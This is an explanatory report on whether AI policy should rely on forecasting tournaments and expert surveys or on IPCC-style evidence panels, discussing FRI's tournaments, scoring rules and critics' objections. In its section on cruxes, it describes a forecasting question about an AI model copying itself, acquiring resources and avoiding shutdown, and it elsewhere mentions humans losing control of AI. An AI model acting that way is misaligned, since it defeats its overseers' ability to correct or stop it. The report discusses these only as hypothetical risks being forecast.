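# Should AI policy rest on expert panels and forecasting tournaments?

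## The case for giving policymakers scored forecasts

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people assign probabilities to future events and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Since 2022 researchers have run forecasting tournaments and surveys on artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them want governments to consult the results when making AI policy. The most active group is the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which builds on the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It says in *About FRI* that its purpose is to improve decisions on high-stakes issues. Critics answer that probabilities for unprecedented events are guesses and cannot justify regulation. Some governments have instead set up assessment panels, in which experts review and summarise existing evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

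The case for scored forecasts starts with disagreement among experts. A minister who asks well-informed people whether AI will bring down civilisation this century may hear "one chance in five" from one adviser and "one in eight hundred" from another, and their qualifications don't settle whom to believe. Tetlock's own work began with a similar puzzle. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would come next. Experts also tend to make predictions too vague for any outcome to contradict. At a June 2026 conference hosted and written up by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock complained that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% one. His remedy is to have people give numerical probabilities and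 then score them against what happens.

### Turning a worry into a scored question

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. Applying that rule to settle the question is called resolution. In spring 2026, for example, FRI asked whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that this did not count, because both models had already been released and the question concerned initial release. Without such rules, two forecasters who disagreed could each claim afterwards to have been right.

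Most tournaments grade each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. A single good score may be luck, so organisers average over many questions.

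The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 70% but reports some other number, q. Her expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest when q is 0.7. Her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasts of very rare events. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, though the first thought it ten times as likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommended a logarithmic score for such questions, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually occurred. On that scale the two forecasters get −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who called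 the event impossible gets minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

Years of this scorekeeping identified what Tetlock calls superforecasters. Most finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency; the rest earned the label on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The best performers in one year tended to stay good in the next, which is the main evidence that the label reflects skill. But they earned it on questions that resolved within about two years, and the AI risks that worry governments most are much further off.

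### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to learn how superforecasters judged those distant risks, and whether debate with domain experts would bring the two groups' views closer together. The domain experts were specialists in the subject of the forecast, chosen for their knowledge and not for past accuracy. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and the 2025 report behind it report that 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts took part, and that they faced 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. An earlier post, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts.

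The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups had to argue with each other before forecasting again. In the final stage, participants could revise their forecasts. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasion. In the design that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed, persuasion is measured by how much an explanation improves its readers' scores. If an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16 and the writer gains 0.20. If the event does not happen, the writer loses 0.20.

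However, organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for accuracy about 2100, because the outcomes were not yet known. For questions like these, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. Organisers can check these predictions within days. They hope that forecasters can best predict each other's answers by thinking carefully about the question themselves.

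Karger and colleagues use an example to show a problem with rewarding forecasters for agreeing. Three forecasters must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. All three could write down zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing her answer alone. The same is true if they all answer 100 million, a figure from a quick web search, or 500 million, the product of serious modelling. The organisers want the third outcome, and getting it depends partly on convincing everyone that at least one player will make an honest effort. Even then, Karger and colleagues concede, teams may agree because they share a mistake.

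The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that the median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, while the median superforecaster put it at 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The figures for human extinction from any cause were 6% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

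These forecasts are a doubtful guide to "what experts think". Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end, as did a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also affect the answers enormously. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought practised forecasters would be less susceptible to this, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

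Very few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for confirmation of their views, and did so more freely because they would not be embarrassed by the outcome of a forecast about 2100. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the format. They recalled slow comment threads, teams of a dozen anonymous usernames, and waits of a week or more for a reply, by which time one participant had forgotten the question.

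### Looking for a question that would settle it

If the format was to blame, a smaller and more intensive exercise should do better. FRI ran one in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It included eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The concerned participants were domain experts suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

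The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Even that small movement owed little to persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

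The more useful part of the project was a search for what the participants called cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. The method relies on conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens first. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might say her estimate would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance occurred and rise to 29.7% if it did not. (Weighted by their chances, the two average 25%, as they must.) The further apart the two estimates are, the more she stands to learn. With such answers from both camps, the researchers could calculate what share of the gap between the camps a given question should close, on average, by 2030.

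One of the best questions asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Resolving it should shrink the gap between the median pair's estimates of catastrophe by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at around 1%, but said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to about 1%. This result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that near-term events would soon show which camp to trust, and Karger has said that it saddened him more than any other.

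The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population or a steep fall in human wellbeing, would occur within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group reasoned from what had happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

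The gap may matter less for policy than it appears. One sceptic wrote that a 1% risk was a high risk, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. If that is right, a minister needs to know whether the risk passes some threshold more than she needs to know its exact size. But the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12%, well under 1%, so the threshold would still be in dispute.

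### A standing panel

Both of these exercises were single events, and opinion about AI changes. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a roughly monthly survey due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, chosen because officials would probably consult them anyway. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer alongside them. FRI sets the resolution rules in advance, ties part of the pay to accuracy and asks for written reasons. It also repeats questions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the eighth wave repeated, for the first time, a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

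Median forecasts can hide wide disagreement. A quarter of experts said that drugs discovered with AI would bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter said less than a tenth. FRI also misworded one result, which it first presented as the average expert giving a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what share of panellists would describe progress as rapid in 2030. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would say so could give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would. FRI corrected the wording and said its main findings still stood.

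The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, best illustrates what a policymaker would receive. The Forecasting Research Institute described two worlds to its panel. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute then asked for the chance, in each world, of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion in the slow world and $70 billion in the rapid one. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an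 AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The panel's forecasts do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe by four-fifths. A world in which AI advances rapidly may also differ in other ways, such as its politics or rivalries between states, and the forecasts reflect all of those differences together. LEAP's comparison of two worlds therefore stops short of isolating the effect of a policy. To do that, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would have forecasters suppose that the policy takes effect at once and everything else stays the same. The absolute reduction in risk is the chance of disaster without the policy minus the chance with it, and officials can rank policies by dividing this reduction by cost.

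A tenth wave of questions, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits under the same two scenarios, and officials would need both sets of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* put the median expert's forecast of US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The forecasts for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 were 500,000 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

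### Why put numbers before a minister?

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, argues that governments already rely on forecasts without stating them. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he observed that congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter, yet hardly anyone says how large. Published median forecasts would give participants a common starting point. A senator could say that she was much less worried than the experts and explain what she thought they had missed. "They might both be wrong," Karger said of the experts and the superforecasters, but people would at least know where they disagreed. He compared this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s and which central bankers follow closely. The comparison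 makes AI forecasting look somewhat better than it is, since economists can check their inflation forecasts against monthly figures. Karger also accepts that researchers do not yet know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events.

Numerical forecasts can also help separate factual disagreements from disagreements about values. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagine two factions that care equally about humanity's future but disagree about restricting dangerous research, because one puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 999 in 1,000. Debating precaution and freedom would not settle their disagreement. Once both have stated their odds, they can look for evidence that would change their estimates. The 2023 AI collaboration showed where to look for such evidence, but it suggests that they might not find much.

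Publicly scoring forecasts would also make experts more accountable. Tetlock told the Harvard conference that prominent experts have little incentive to commit themselves, because "the best they can do is tie" and they risk their standing if they turn out wrong. A public record of scores would change that, at least for questions that resolve while people still care about the answers. The record would also show failures, and XPT participants have already had to accept that they underestimated AI progress.

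Advocates of forecasting accept that accuracy fades as forecasts reach further ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treat a forecast's usefulness as its accuracy multiplied by how early it arrives, so a perfect warning that comes too late is useless, as is an early one that is no better than chance. They guess, and say they are guessing, that usefulness peaks five to ten years ahead if accuracy decays quickly and twenty to forty years ahead if it decays slowly. They advise policymakers to rely mainly on forecasts for the next few years and to revise policy as the results come in. The century-long extinction odds, which critics find the least acceptable basis for policy, are therefore less central to the case than headlines suggest.

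Some analysts still use the long-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, treats the XPT's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophe, while acknowledging that they may be wrong. Officials have been slower to do so. Karger told Rodriguez that there was less evidence so far that such judgement-based forecasts are useful than there was for weather or economic models. He added that a policymaker will find it hard to act on a "black box number" from strangers when her own analysts can explain their reasoning, which is one reason LEAP includes written rationales. At Harvard, he urged researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about instead of those in the academic literature.

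### Markets and open platforms

Prediction markets are another source of forecasts. A contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading until it moves. The economist Robin Hanson, their best-known advocate, has long proposed that voters choose a government's goals and that betting markets be used to predict which policies would achieve them. Metaculus, an online platform, collects and scores probability forecasts without any betting. Markets update continuously, and overconfident traders tend to lose money. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts in which forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly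 consequential areas. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still prefer to poll forecasters on existential risks, because polls have tended to beat markets on questions that take months or years to resolve and are better at revealing who is skilled. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that markets and Metaculus cover only a small range of general-interest questions, so an official with a specific question may find no forecast there.

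Alexander expects AI systems to fill that gap. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that FRI found parity on its own benchmark in July 2026, though *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) reports that the professionals stayed narrowly ahead in Metaculus's spring contest. Cheap forecasts would let a ministry ask about every clause of a bill. But ministries mostly need to know what will happen if they act, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasts first among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

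## The case against basing policy on the odds of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the odds of AI wiping out humanity have no basis. The two Princeton computer scientists don't mind such forecasting as an academic exercise, or companies using it, but they object to governments acting on it.

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deriving her estimate from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction by AI.

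### Where could the number come from?

An insurer prices a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might shift the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to assign to a reference class. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015, but Tetlock has pointed out that it could still count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than anything on Tetlock's scale. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

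Estimates of extreme events can be unreliable even when data are plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical curve, and extended the curve to cover the death of everyone on Earth. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises against taking seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve could cut the estimate a thousandfold.

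Theory can make up for a lack of past cases when the system is simple enough. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as the human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than the astronomers', and the estimates don't cover the risk of losing control of AI.

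The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and judgements in the XPT differed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to show on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the difference is at least a hundredfold, even though the participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The written rationales contained speculation, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and kills everyone by accident. Averaging the forecasts would not help if the forecasters share a bias, and they may. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it may be more likely to take up forecasting. Forecasters in later tournaments could also anchor on the XPT's published medians, because reciprocal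 scoring rewards them for guessing what others will say.

Still, the spread in the forecasts proves only that many of the forecasters are badly wrong. An official who has to decide anyway might do better with their guesses than with her own. Narayanan and Kapoor need a further premise about what governments owe their citizens to rule out using the forecasts.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

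A government has to justify its laws because citizens can't ignore them as they could a betting tip. Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. It would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask for better grounds than a forecaster's hunch.

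They also worry about how officials would use such a number. When even a 1% risk is multiplied by billions of lives, the expected loss seems to justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. Officials who don't do this calculation may not grasp how large the risk is. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

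A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. This claim about risk is also a forecast about something unprecedented, with no reference class. They reply that whoever wants to restrict people bears the burden of proof, so they examine the reasons for overestimating the risk and set aside the reasons for underestimating it.

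The principle is less one-sided than the essay suggests. People exposed to danger from someone else's AI system never agreed to it, and they too could reasonably reject a policy whose only defence is that nobody can measure the danger. Not knowing the odds is not by itself a reason to leave AI unrestricted. Some of the essay's advice still holds despite this objection, namely that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked only that the policies also do good if the risk is high.

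Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, effects on jobs or military spending on AI. These events are common enough for forecasters to build a track record, and the policies that depend on them usually impose less on people. But they worry about how the milestones are defined. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. Narayanan later co-authored the LEAP paper, whose questions are mostly about milestones. Experts there still disagree despite clear definitions. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each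 expert's own uncertainty.

### How long would it take to catch an alarmist?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot make up for a missing explanation, because no feasible record could expose a forecaster who habitually overstates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They estimate that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or around a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better score.

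Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. One of them may get easier questions or luckier outcomes, and this noise is much larger than the effect of the 1% floor. But tournaments can set everyone the same questions. This report's own calculation shows how far the Brier figure then falls.

Call the floor ε, so ε = 0.01. If an event's true probability p is below the floor, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3 over all such events. Only one question in a hundred falls below the floor. On the other 99 the forecasters give identical answers and get identical scores, whatever happens, so those questions add no noise. Across all questions, her average disadvantage is ε³/3 and the standard deviation of the score difference is about ε²/√3. Averaging over N questions divides the standard deviation by √N, and a 95% chance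 of detection requires the disadvantage to be 1.645 times what remains. This gives

N ≈ 3 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 8 / 0.01² ≈ 80,000.

If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, they need fewer questions, about 8/ε, or 800. This figure is rough because only about four of those 800 events would happen. Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are in fact nearly impossible, probably none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one.

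A tournament of eight hundred questions would be large but not absurd. It would be harder to find hundreds of rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for forecasting skill to carry over. A good record on asteroid strikes or bank failures would be little evidence of skill at forecasting superintelligence. The claim about track records therefore depends on the lack of a reference class, and the trillion figure adds little to it.

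Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, since the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range, though they state more exactly in a footnote that she should report the mean. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 0.01% and a 40% chance that it is 10%. Her best report is about 4%. This is the correct probability given her uncertainty, although it looks inflated because it is far above the value she thinks most likely.

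### Forecasts in words

Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts in words, and that calling a risk "negligible" is just a less clear prediction. She also argued that the lack of a reference class shouldn't stop anyone from forecasting. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to ask how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds of their being used again. Her main example was the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, some press commentators flatly denied that Russia would invade, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase Tetlock complains about.

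Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters do well on events like an invasion for which troops are already massing, so the example doesn't show that they can forecast extinction by 2100. Hickman is more persuasive when she says that these exercises help policymakers largely by identifying the precursors of catastrophe. Officials could then decide in advance what to do if one appeared. On that view the headline probability matters much less, which partly concedes her opponents' point.

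### Separating ignorance from chance

Another response is to keep the mathematics but replace the single probability with two numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) starts with an observer who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, she might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But she knows of only one star among the six sides, so her "Belief" in a star is 1/6. She can rule out only the two blank sides, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, measures her ignorance of the three sides she hasn't seen.

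Lohn proposes that experts on AI divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability of a catastrophe is then the share for it divided by the combined shares for and against. An expert who answers 25, 75 and 0 and another who answers 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 would both report a 25% chance, although the first has largely ruled out a catastrophe and the second knows almost nothing. Their answers differ in Plausibility, the share for a catastrophe plus the share for ignorance, which is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A minister would presumably want to know about this difference, which the probability alone doesn't show.

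Lohn also gives rules for combining experts who have independent evidence. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another 20%, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe. Yager's rule multiplies these shares, so the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The remaining 29%, where they contradict each other, is treated as ignorance. The combined Belief is 3% and the Plausibility 32%. But if the analyst treats each expert's remainder as ignorance, the same rule gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The analyst therefore has to ask the experts what they meant, because this assumption changes Belief about tenfold.

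Lohn concedes that the combining rules sometimes give paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may prove less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. Lohn also expects that an honest account of ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and so encourage more aggressive regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same ignorance but advise against restricting AI development.

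### How wording moves the answer

Rephrasing a question can change these numbers greatly, which suggests that they don't reflect settled beliefs. The best-known example is the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave even odds only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, let alone 69 years later. Critics also complain of non-response bias, because most of the researchers invited did not reply and those who did may have held stronger views about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions.

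Wording can move the public's estimates much further. In its survey alongside the XPT, FRI tried asking for odds instead of percentages, after showing people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median answer for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, so at least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the pull of whatever numbers a person has in mind. People asked for a percentage tend to think of numbers between 1 and 100, while people asked for odds tend to think of lotteries.

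LEAP's question about rapid AI progress had a less obvious flaw. FRI asked forecasters what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, because it could score those predictions but not a bare opinion about whether progress was "rapid". The answers are hard to convert back into forecasters' own probabilities. Suppose a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. At least one respondent admitted giving his own probability instead. The corrected wording in *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement, doesn't establish what question respondents thought they were answering.

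A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that the scenarios left no option for anyone who expected less progress than the slowest one described. In that scenario, AI by 2030 could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. An FRI researcher answered that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and agreed that FRI should say so when presenting the results. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who interpret the scenario so differently may give the same answer but mean opposite things by it.

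### Why "if" is not "because"

A minister choosing a policy needs to know what it would cause, and she can't learn that from a conditional forecast, even if the question is perfectly worded and the forecasters are skilled. Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A good forecaster may say yes, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then persist. The forecaster's answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether voting for Democrats harms the economy.

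Forecasts about AI laws can mislead in the same way, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening AI accident. A strict law passes 80% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time without one. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the accident happens and 1% if it doesn't. The law halves the risk in both cases. An accurate forecaster would then put the risk at 3.5% if the law passes and about 1.5% if it doesn't. The law looks harmful because it is more likely to pass after an accident, when the risk is already higher.

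Forecasters could deal with this by holding the accident fixed, along with anything else that affects both the law and the risk. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but not for an AI forecaster. At least one company already tries something like this, though no studies yet show how well it works. To measure this kind of skill, FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

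Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI policy also lacks an obvious "do nothing" baseline. Astronomers can state the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. A forecaster asked for the risk "without the policy" therefore has to make up the scenario she is comparing against.

### Is forecasting worth the money?

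In 2026 the argument spread to forecasting's own supporters. FRI has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists two grants to FRI totalling $6.3 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records another $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts. On 25 February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI forecasting and reasoning, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants from other budgets, including its AI programme.

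A former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold went further in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argued that speculative grants make sense only if donors stop when nothing comes of them. He said other causes had freed hens from cages and saved lives from malaria, but he could find no case of a forecast leading to a demonstrably better decision. He thought the money kept coming because forecasting had become part of effective altruist culture, and warned that it is an enjoyable game that gives people the illusion of being productive. His accounting was loose in places. He had listed the Swift Centre as receiving millions, but accepted the correction when it denied this.

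Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied in the comments and acknowledged his stake in the question. He said that FRI's work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities and had reached senior US national security officials, but that he could not disclose most of the details. He granted that forecasting's impact was "far from the dream" he had long held for it, and that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on AI capabilities. The critic replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it.

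Rosenberg gave one public example of a changed decision. The XPT's participants expected AI systems to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their forecasts on those benchmarks did little to explain why they disagreed about AI's impact. This helped prompt Open Philanthropy, FRI's own funder, to call for proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg wrote under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that FRI had mainly shared the confidential cases with its funders and left the funders to judge their value.

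## The case for panels that assess evidence

A government that distrusts estimates of the odds of catastrophe still needs to know what scientists have learned about AI. The usual model for a panel that would inform it is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own.

### How the climate panel works

Governments control the first and last steps in producing an IPCC report, and scientists write the report in between. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the process. Member governments agree on the outline, schedule and budget, and nominate experts. The IPCC's bureau picks the authors from those nominees. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and both experts and governments comment on a second. The IPCC later publishes every comment with the authors' response. Finally, government delegates meet with the authors to approve a summary for policymakers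 line by line, and accept the much longer full report as a whole.

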